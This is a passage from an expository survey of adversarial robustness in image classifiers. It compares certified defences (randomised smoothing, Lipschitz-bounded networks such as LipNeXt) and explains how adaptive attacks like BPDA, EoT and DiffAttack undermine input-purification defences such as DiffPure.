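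After full training, the best network correctly classified 93.47% of clean images. Of those, it still classified 47.88% correctly under FGSM, compared with 39.73% for the network the search started from, but only 0.13% under 20-step PGD. Valentim and colleagues say it would be misleading to call the network robust. Its structure did not help adversarial training either. With the same adversarial training, it scored 40.40% under AutoAttack, compared with 47.13% for the starting network, although the much larger evolved network may have needed different training settings.

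The search selected for resistance to a one-step attack, and that is what it produced. One-step adversarial training can fail in the same way. The result suggests that any search for robust structures needs to test candidates against a stronger attack, which would bring back much of the computation that building robustness into the network is meant to avoid.

### Where a filter ends and an architecture begins

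For linear filters, there is no mathematical difference. If g is a blur and w is a filter in the network's first layer, then

w ∗ (g ∗ x) = (w ∗ g) ∗ x

where ∗ stands for convolution, the operation of sliding a filter across an image. Blurring the image and then applying w gives the same result as applying the single filter w ∗ g to the original, apart from effects at the image's borders. A 13 × 13 blur followed by a 3 × 3 filter combines into one filter of 15 × 15. The enlarged first layer of Suresh and colleagues could therefore reproduce any 13 × 13 blur placed in front of the original layer. It has the freedom to learn something better, but also to learn something worse.

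Nonlinear filters don't merge as neatly, but a median filter or even a diffusion purifier followed by a classifier is still one large function from images to labels. A white-box attacker can treat the combination as one network.

In practice, though, a filter can go in front of a finished classifier, while a new first layer requires retraining the network. Guo and colleagues' defence changed from one to the other when they retrained their classifier on filtered images. The distinction also affects testing. An attack program computes gradients through everything inside the network by default, but a tester can leave out a separate filter, as Dai and colleagues did with their blur.

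This weakens the argument for native designs that work by filtering, because the objection to filters applies to them too. In Suresh and colleagues' own tests, PGD at 4/255 produced perturbations with strong high frequencies against an ordinary network. Against a network with the enlarged layer, the perturbations were concentrated at very low frequencies, which the layer lets through, so the attack had adapted to the filter without being given any information about it.

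Fort and Lakshminarayanan's low-resolution copies are blurred images, and an attacker can adapt to them in the same way. Their vote across layers is more truly a change to the network, because it depends on what happens after the first layer.

Oscillating neurons also smooth, since each one moves towards or away from its neighbours. If an attack turns all the neurons in one region by the same angle, they stay aligned and the connections between them don't correct the error, just as a mean filter doesn't remove a uniform change in brightness. But smoothing can't fully explain the scores, because the neurons with four coordinates have almost no robustness, even though they also align with their neighbours and their connections have the same reach as those of the neurons with two.

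## The case for defences that come with a proof

A robustness score measured with one attack can fall when someone designs a better one, as happened to most of the defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues re-examined. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes this history as a cat-and-mouse game. Supporters of certified defences want to end it with proofs, which hold whether or not anyone has thought of the attack yet.

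Such a proof guarantees only that the network's answer is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a network can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a valid certificate for that answer. Certified accuracy therefore also requires the predicted label to be correct.

One way to get a proof is to have a solver check every allowed change to a trained network's input. Exact checking is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, and when Cohen and colleagues surveyed exact methods in 2019, none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Faster methods check a simplified version of the problem, so they sometimes fail to certify a robust prediction. Checking also does not make the network more robust. For an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, even a perfect solver would only confirm that nearly every image has adversarial examples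 at 8/255.

Researchers therefore build classifiers that are easy to certify. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the two leading methods for ℓ2 changes are randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input, and Lipschitz-bounded networks, which restrict the weights.

### Randomised smoothing

Take any classifier f and an image x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often assigns to noisy copies of x:

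g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + z) = c ), with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Each entry of the noise z is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the leading class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

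An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally can change each by at most 0.64/√3,072 ≈ 0.0115 before leaving this radius. That is about 2.9/255, a little over a third of the usual budget of 8/255.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, where pB = 1 − pA and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(pA). The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. The only known fact about f is that it labels 90% of the original cloud correctly. Cohen and colleagues identify the classifier with that accuracy that would lose the most accuracy after the shift. All its errors lie on the side the cloud moves towards, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

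Along any single direction, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation 0.5. If 90% of the cloud is on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 from the image. A slide of 0.3 leaves the boundary 0.68 standard deviations away, and 75% of the votes are still correct. A slide of 0.64 puts the boundary through the middle of the cloud and ties the vote. Every other classifier that starts with 90% does at least as well. In general, the correct class keeps its majority as long as

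Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ) > ½

This also explains why so much noise gives such a small radius. The noise in the example has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7, about 43 times the radius, but nearly all of that length is in directions the attacker isn't using.

The theorem holds for any f, whatever its size, design or training, which is why smoothing worked on ImageNet when other certified methods could not. The radius is also tight, meaning it is the largest that pA and pB alone can guarantee. For any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same two probabilities would change its answer.

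In use, the operator sees only the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. A certificate for that image is still informative. If its radius is 0.64, every image within 0.64 of the one received gets the same label, so an attack that moved the original by less than that cannot have changed its label.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

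1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use one minus that bound for pB.
4. If the lower bound is above ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be fresh because the most common class in the first may have come out ahead partly by luck. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are assigned the guessed class, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63.

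Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the maximum is 3.2σ. Larger radii require a larger σ, and the extra noise makes images harder to recognise.

Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. On ImageNet, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 had 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy. For a radius of 1.0 the figures were 37% and 57%, and for 3.0 they were 12% and 44%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noise does little to protect an ordinary classifier, but here it raises pA, and by the theorem a higher pA guarantees protection against larger perturbations in every direction, including the worst one.

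### A denoiser for an existing classifier

A classifier trained only on clean photographs usually fails under heavy noise, so smoothing it directly gives almost no certificates. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) solved this by placing a denoiser D in front of the unchanged classifier f and smoothing the combination, f(D(x + z)). The theorem applies because it treats the combination as one classifier.

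The denoiser has a much easier task than the input filters it resembles. A filter has to remove a pattern that the attacker chose, possibly with the filter in mind, while the denoiser only has to remove normally distributed noise that the defender added. The certificate is still valid if the denoiser leaves the attacker's perturbation in place.

Salman and colleagues certified more images when they trained the denoiser to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one than when they trained it only to restore pixels. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 4% without a denoiser to 33% with one. It was 31% when they trained the denoiser on other networks and treated the classifier as a black box. This black-box approach let them add certificates to four commercial image-recognition services. Training the classifier itself on noisy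 images gave a much higher certified accuracy, 52%.

Diffusion models narrowed that gap, since removing normally distributed noise is exactly what they learn to do. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) combined an off-the-shelf diffusion model with an off-the-shelf classifier and got better certificates than custom denoisers had. The method picks the point in the diffusion process where the noise level matches σ, meaning (1 − α)/α = σ², and scales the noisy image to x_t = √α · (x + z). The model estimates the noise as e, and a single step removes it:

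x̂ = ( x_t − √(1 − α) · e ) / √α

DiffPure, by comparison, denoises in many steps and comes with no guarantee.

The noise estimate e is never perfect. If the noise is z = σn, with n standard normal, the denoised image is x̂ = x + σ(n − e), so its error grows with σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, argue that the classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on. They change the noise by one gradient step to increase the classifier's loss after denoising, then fine-tune the classifier on the denoised images. This is close to adversarial training, except that the attack alters the noise instead of the image.

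On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, an unchanged ResNet-110 behind the diffusion model had 45.2% certified accuracy. Fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images raised it to 57.0%, and Hedayatnia and colleagues' method raised it to 62.8%. The highest certified accuracies thus come from changing the classifier, which denoised smoothing was meant to avoid.

### A limit on how fast scores can change

A Lipschitz-bounded network needs no noise and no vote. Let F(x) be its list of class scores. The network has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of images,

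‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

A perturbation of length d can then move the score list by at most Ld. The attacker wants to close the margin M, the gap between the highest score and the next one. The most efficient way is to lower the first and raise the second by equal amounts. A movement of length Ld splits into Ld/√2 for each, so the gap shrinks by at most 2Ld/√2 = √2·Ld. The prediction can't change while √2·Ld is less than M, which gives the safe radius

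R = M / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.9, the radius is 0.64, the same as in the smoothing example. Computing it takes one forward pass, and the guarantee does not depend on chance.

The formula applies to almost any ordinary network, but L is usually too large for the guarantee to be useful, because the constants of successive layers multiply. If each of 20 layers can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the bound for the whole network is 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300, and even a margin of 10 guarantees a radius of only about 0.002. Ordinary networks really are sensitive, though the bound may exaggerate how much. In Brau and colleagues' example, a ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, and a change of size about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network with L = 1 had a much smaller margin on the same image but a certified radius of 0.24.

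Randomised smoothing uses the same principle. Brau and colleagues show that applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share of each class gives a score that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The gap between two such scores therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives exactly Cohen and colleagues' radius.

### Keeping L at 1 without weakening the network

A designer can keep L at or below 1 by ensuring that no layer stretches the difference between any two inputs. But the layers may then shrink differences. If 32 layers each shrink the useful signal by 10%, only about 3% of it survives, and the margins shrink with it. The certificate still divides these margins by 1, so the certified radii are tiny.

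Orthogonal layers avoid this. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing its ℓ2 length. A stack of these layers also preserves length and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

The activation functions between the layers should also preserve a vector's length. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it turns (3, −4) into (3, 0) and cuts the length from 5 to 3. MinMax sorts each pair instead, turning (−4, 3) into (3, −4), which keeps the length the same. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, which also preserves the length.

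Theorems support the claim that such networks remain expressive. Networks that use sorting can approximate any function with the same Lipschitz limit, and so can ReLU networks with suitable shortcut connections. Brau and colleagues caution that these results cover functions with a single output, whereas a classifier has one for each class. The sorting theorem also uses ℓ∞ geometry and doesn't transfer directly to ℓ2 certificates.

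Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal while changing them. One option adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², but this only brings the matrices close to orthogonal. Another computes W from unrestricted numbers θ by a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which always gives an orthogonal matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the result is a rotation, and training chooses the angle. This method has to run the formula throughout training. Hu and colleagues avoid this by storing the orthogonal matrix itself and applying a small rotation at each update. Computing a small rotation takes only a few matrix multiplications, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

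Convolutions were a further obstacle. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter applied to one channel at a time preserves all lengths only if it shifts the image, possibly with its sign reversed. Any blur therefore loses some signal. Their network, LipNeXt, has no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, some in each direction, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out the usual transformer.

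Finally, training has to produce wide margins. One common loss subtracts √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so the loss is low only if that score exceeds every other class's score by enough to certify a radius of ε.

This is native robustness in the strict sense. The limit on L comes from the network's structure and holds for any weights the design allows. Training uses an unusual loss but no adversarial examples, and the input is not cleaned first. Habibi and colleagues' oscillating networks could lose more than half their robust accuracy between runs with the same listed settings, and only an attack revealed the drop. If a Lipschitz-bounded network trains badly, its margins are small, and anyone can calculate the small radii from its scores without an attack.

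### The best certified accuracies

The table gives some of the strongest results from 2025 and 2026. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the small and large radii.

| Dataset | Method | Clean (%) | Certified (%) at each ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 92.7 | 81.7 at 0.14; 68.6 at 0.28; 55.8 at 0.42 |
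| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2 | 69.6 at 0.25; 62.8 at 0.50; 46.6 at 1.00 |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 57.0 | 41.2 at 0.14 |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 41.0 | 22.4 at 1.00 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79 | 74 at 0.50; 64 at 1.00; 56 at 1.50 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing and LipNeXt perform about equally well at radii near 0.25. Smoothing does better at larger radii, while LipNeXt classifies many more clean images correctly. On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their sampling error is about five points. That is roughly the size of their lead over earlier diffusion-based smoothing, but much too small to explain their 40-point lead over LipNeXt at radius 1.0.

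LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 result depends partly on generated training images. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network without using these images, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. This is the same robust overfitting that affects adversarial training. For a network with 256 million weights, adding generated images raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 from 73.2% to 79.2%.

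Most attack scores use an ℓ∞ budget, so they are not directly comparable with these figures. But an ℓ2 certificate covers every ℓ∞ change of size ε if its radius is at least ε√3,072, which is 1.74 for the standard budget of 8/255. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports only 8.83% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network still classifies 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255.

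At smaller budgets, certified accuracy can exceed the accuracy that some other networks reach under attack. A certified radius of only 0.22 covers a budget of 1/255, so LipNeXt has at least 68.6% robust accuracy at that budget, or 58.8% without generated images. Suresh and colleagues' network with an enlarged first layer scored 55.14% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Their network is far smaller than LipNeXt, so this is not a fair comparison of the designs. However, a future attack could lower their score but not LipNeXt's certified accuracy.

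### Small radii, one norm and lower clean accuracy

Critics of certificates object first that the certified radius is too small. On ImageNet, a radius of 1.0 covers changing one value by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values equally, the radius covers only about two-thirds of a step per value.

One reply is that a certificate gives only a minimum radius. The smoothing theorem has to allow for the worst classifier consistent with the votes, and a real network may resist much larger changes. Cohen and colleagues also note that larger images tolerate more noise. In an image four times as wide and four times as high, averaging over 16 neighbouring pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and the radius can be four times as large. The larger radius helps against an attacker who concentrates the change, but not against one who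 spreads it evenly, because the change allowed per pixel is then the radius divided by √n, and √n also grows by a factor of four.

The restriction to ℓ2 is harder to remove. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a margin theorem for other norms, and for ℓ∞ the √2 in the formula becomes 2. But orthogonal layers preserve only ℓ2 length. For example, rotating (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives about (0, 1.41), which has the same ℓ2 length but a larger ℓ∞ norm.

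Smoothing can use other kinds of noise, and guarantees in different norms protect against different attackers. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 75.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, where ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An attacker within that radius can change three values completely, but can change each value by only a quarter of a brightness step if the changes are spread evenly over the whole image.

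Clean accuracy is the price of a larger radius. Sun and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with an off-the-shelf diffusion model and classifier:

| Noise σ | Certified (%) at 0 | at 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 4.89 |

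The zeros occur because these tests used only 10,000 noisy copies, which limited the radius at σ = 0.25 to at most 0.80.

Sun and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. The usual theorem doesn't cover this, since an attacker might change σ by altering the image. They prove that the certificate still holds if σ stays constant within the certified radius, and they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify the choice. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the choice of σ and for the classification. Compared with a fixed σ of 0.5, their fine-tuned system raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from zero to 6.65% but lowered it at radius 0.5 from 49.46% to 45.27%.

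LipNeXt is a better answer to the complaint about clean accuracy, at least on small images. It reaches 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, only a point below Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy is still a problem on larger images, where LipNeXt reaches 57.0% on ImageNet.

### Many forward passes and a small chance of error

Smoothing needs many forward passes. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for ImageNet's 50,000 test images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes estimating the radius with a separate model instead. Diffusion denoisers make each pass slower. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per input for standard smoothing, even with a tenth as many noisy copies and a newer processor.

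A user who wants only the label needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of them. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The label is still robust if the original image has a certificate, but an attacker can force the system to abstain by moving the image to just inside the certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

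Hu and colleagues object that smoothing certificates hold only with high probability. With the usual settings, the procedure has up to a one in a thousand chance of returning a radius that is too large. They consider this unacceptable for security-critical systems, and say that lowering the risk takes many more samples. But lowering it is easier than they suggest. If all 100,000 noisy copies agree, reducing the risk to one in a million with the same number of samples lowers the largest radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy barely depends on the chosen level of risk.

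Lipschitz certificates avoid sampling error, but programming errors can still make them wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one widely cited certifier that found flaws that made its output meaningless. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though many adversarial examples existed within that distance.

Some certifiers also estimate each layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. If each estimate is 5% too low in a network of 32 layers, the bound on L can be about five times too small and the radius five times too large. Methods that approach it from above remove this error. Low-precision arithmetic, which LipNeXt relies on for fast training, is another source of doubt. Sun and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify their theorems, but this check does not cover the program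 that calculates the radius.

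## Whether input cleaning survives an attacker who knows about it

A filter and a classifier together form one larger classifier, so an attacker who knows about the filter can search for adversarial examples that fool the combined system. Most early tests of filters did not account for such attacks.

### A filter is one more layer

Suppose a matrix F stands for a linear filter, such as a blur, and a linear classifier with weights w scores the filtered image. If the attacker changes the image x by η, the new score is

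w·F(x + η) = w·Fx + (Fᵀw)·η

The attacker therefore faces a linear classifier with weights Fᵀw. With a limit of ε on each value, the largest possible shift is

ε‖Fᵀw‖₁ = ε Σ|(Fᵀw)ᵢ|

This is zero only if Fᵀw is zero, and then the classifier gives every image the same score.

In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 let an attacker with ε = 8/255 shift the score by 0.96. Suppose the signs are random and the defender adds a 3 × 3 mean filter. The old attack, designed for the classifier alone, shifts the score by only about 0.11. An attack designed for the filter and classifier together shifts it by about 0.26. The filter helps, but an attacker who knows about it can shift the score more than twice as far as the old attack does.

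In *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018) added a 3 × 3 mean filter as an extra convolution layer in front of a deep ImageNet classifier. They then attacked the combined network, changing each input value by at most 4/255. The network gave 95.4% of the images the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

The same images had a success rate of only 3.2% when the filter was absent. Keeping the filter secret may not protect the model, however, because an attacker can target both cases at once. Addad and colleagues did this by adding together the losses with and without the filter, and their attack succeeded on 99.9% of images without the filter and 98.4% with it.

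### BPDA and EoT

A blur has a usable gradient, but rounding and JPEG compression do not. Their output stays constant when a pixel value changes slightly, then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has nothing to follow. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, gets around this by using the fact that a filter has to keep the picture recognisable, so g(x) ≈ x. A function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1, and the attacker uses this slope in place of the filter's own:

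1. Apply the real filter g to the current image x and run the classifier on g(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, at g(x).
3. Use the result as the gradient with respect to x, as if the filter were not there.
4. Take a PGD step, return to the budget if necessary, and repeat.

Rounding to four bits turns a smooth ramp of brightness into a staircase with steps 17/255 wide and 17/255 high. Each step is flat, but over several steps the output rises as fast as the input, so a slope of 1 is right on average. The individual gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations.

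The attacker skips the filter only when calculating the gradient. Leaving it out of the first step too would mean attacking a different system, and Athalye and colleagues found that this made the attack far weaker or useless. If the filter changes the image a lot, the attacker can replace the slope of 1 with the gradient of a smooth function that imitates the filter.

Random filters cause a different problem, because a perturbation that works for one random draw may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) looks for a perturbation that works on average. If t is a random filter, then

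∇ₓ E_t[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E_t[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ]

The left side is the gradient the attacker wants, and the right side is an average the attacker can estimate by sampling. At each step, the attacker draws k random filters, computes a gradient for each, and moves the image along the average gradient. Ten draws take ten times as much computation as one and cut the random error by a factor of about three. If the filter is also non-differentiable, the attacker computes each of the k gradients with BPDA.

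### What happened to the 2018 defences

With these tools, Athalye and colleagues attacked the nine defences from the 2018 conference. Their attacker knew the weights and the distribution of any randomness, but not the actual random draw. Four of the defences changed the input before classification and had a published score to compare with:

| Defence | Dataset and limit | Published accuracy under attack (%) | After the new attack (%) |
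|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, quilting and other transformations (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet, normalised ℓ2 0.01 | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46 | 9 |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50 | 0 |

Athalye and colleagues broke bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) alone, random cropping and resizing with Expectation over Transformation (EoT) alone, and total variation minimization and quilting with both. Xie and colleagues, who proposed a defense based on random resizing, had considered an attack over all the possible sizes and positions but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Using EoT with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), Athalye and colleagues reduced that defense's accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack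 as successful only if the system misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. PixelDefend, an early purifier, uses a generative model to look for the most probable image near the input. Its designers thought attacking the whole process end to end was impractical because the gradients would vanish, but BPDA avoids computing those gradients.

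Defense-GAN, another early purifier, did better. It replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect search would return unchanged. The actual search is imperfect and altered them enough to block many of the attacks. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy came from the imperfect search, so a better search would have weakened the defence.

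The two defences that did not rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce accuracy below the level that Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

### Why diffusion purifiers are harder to attack

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares three attacks against simple filters and diffusion purifiers, using 500 ImageNet-style images with perturbations of up to 4/255. The attackers had the classifier's weights but no access to the target purifiers, so they developed the attacks against a different diffusion purifier, shortened to three denoising steps. The table gives the share of images that each attack caused the system to misclassify.

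| Purifier | PGD on the classifier alone (%) | BPDA and EoT (%) | Gradients through the short purifier, with EoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 32.8 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| 5 × 5 mean filter | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
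| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 15.8 | 58.0 |

The last five purifiers use diffusion models. The paper attributes BPDA's weaker results against them to its slope of 1, which suits only filters that barely change the image. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a purifier that shrank every change equally would not affect the attack's steps. Diffusion purifiers shrink changes more in some directions than in others, which a slope of 1 does not capture. SSNI is an exception among the diffusion purifiers. It also had the highest clean accuracy of the eight, perhaps because it adjusts the noise to each image and alters many images less.

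The last column shows that keeping a purifier secret does not reliably protect it. Attacks developed on one public purifier succeeded against the others 79% of the time on average and took 2.3 minutes per image. The success rate depends on which purifier the attacker practices on, though, and attacks developed on a mean filter succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

An attacker with full access to a purifier still has to compute its gradients. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three obstacles to doing this for the purifier DiffPure. DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers hundreds of times, so the gradient has to pass back through thousands of layers and may vanish or explode. Storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory, and the random noise makes the gradients unstable.

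Kang and colleagues solved the memory problem by saving only the image at each denoising step. They then worked backwards, recomputing one step at a time and discarding its intermediate calculations before moving to the next. To keep the gradient from vanishing, they also made the attack push the partly denoised image at intermediate steps away from the noisy image at the same noise level. Compared with the best earlier attacks, their method lowered robust accuracy by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and more than 10 points on ImageNet at 4/255.

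### DiffPure's falling scores

Nie and colleagues' score of 70.64% for DiffPure, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, came from running AutoAttack with gradients that were only approximate.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) lowered the figure to 46.84%, using PGD with EoT and computing gradients through a coarser copy of the denoising process. Accuracy fell as the copy became finer, from 62.93% when its steps were 25 times as long as DiffPure's own to 50.12% at ten times and 46.84% at five times. The paper also found PGD with EoT generally stronger than AutoAttack against diffusion purifiers, by a margin that grew with the amount of noise. AutoAttack scores for purifiers, including several of the newer ones described earlier, are therefore probably too high.

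*ADBM* (2024) objected that even the 2023 attack had not used the full gradient, and that another team had used the full gradient but with too few steps or random draws. Liu and Wei report that the new evaluation gave 45.83%, so addressing these objections made little difference to the score. In 2022, DiffPure appeared to beat the best comparable adversarially trained network by about five points. After the re-evaluations, it was almost 20 points behind.

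Accuracy dropped much more when the attacker knew the exact random numbers that the purifier would use on the image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion network. Accuracy fell by about 30 points, from 47.27% under PGD with EoT to 16.8% when the attacker had the random numbers.

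Liu and colleagues also separated the noise that the purifier adds at the start from the noise it adds while denoising. When the attacker knew only the starting noise, much of the robustness remained. With DDIM, which adds no noise while denoising, an attacker who knew the starting noise removed almost all of the robustness. This is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, that the starting noise drowns out the attack, because the amount of starting noise was the same whether or not the attacker knew the noise.

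Liu and Wei ran similar tests on their own purifiers in 2025:

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Attack with one draw per gradient | With EoT | Randomness fixed and known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, PGD | 86.0 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255, BPDA | 67.2 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

The ImageNet figures are probably too high, since all three attacks used BPDA.

They explain the gap between the last two columns by the direction of the attack. With the random draw fixed, the purifier and classifier form an ordinary network with its own worst direction. The perturbations for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and a perturbation from EoT had a correlation of 0.17 with the best one for a particular draw. If only movement in the worst direction counts, the EoT attack is about as effective as a perfectly aimed attack one-sixth its size.

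To check whether only that movement counts, they took 1,000 images and an unprotected classifier and gradually turned the perturbation from a random direction towards the worst one, keeping its length constant. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the path. They expected a sharp drop like this if a perturbation works only once it points closely enough towards the worst direction.

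### Can an attacker know the random draw?

One argument for the higher scores is that the attacker has to choose a perturbation before the purifier draws its noise. Athalye and colleagues put the same limit on their own attacker, and the random draw resembles the secret key that the rule from cryptography lets a defender keep. On this view, the 59.3% in Liu and Wei's test is the relevant figure, because the attack behind the 23.7% is not possible in practice.

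Liu and Wei call the difference between the two figures gradient masking. That seems too strong if the attacker gets only one try. The worst directions differ so much between draws that there may be no single perturbation that fools the system on most of them, in which case some of the protection is real. However, 59.3% is an upper bound, and a better search might find perturbations that work more often.

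An attacker may also be able to predict the random draw. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and Liu and colleagues note that an attacker who learns the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. A careful operator can prevent this, so it is a weakness of bad implementations more than of purification.

Randomness in a defence can help an attacker who keeps trying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If the system classifies the image correctly with probability p on each try, it does so on all of N independent tries with probability p^N. For p = 0.9, this is 35% after ten tries and 12% after twenty. A system without randomness gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image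 doesn't help the attacker. In the paper's tests of randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, the random version became less robust than one with fixed noise as the number of tries grew, even with 100 noisy copies per prediction.

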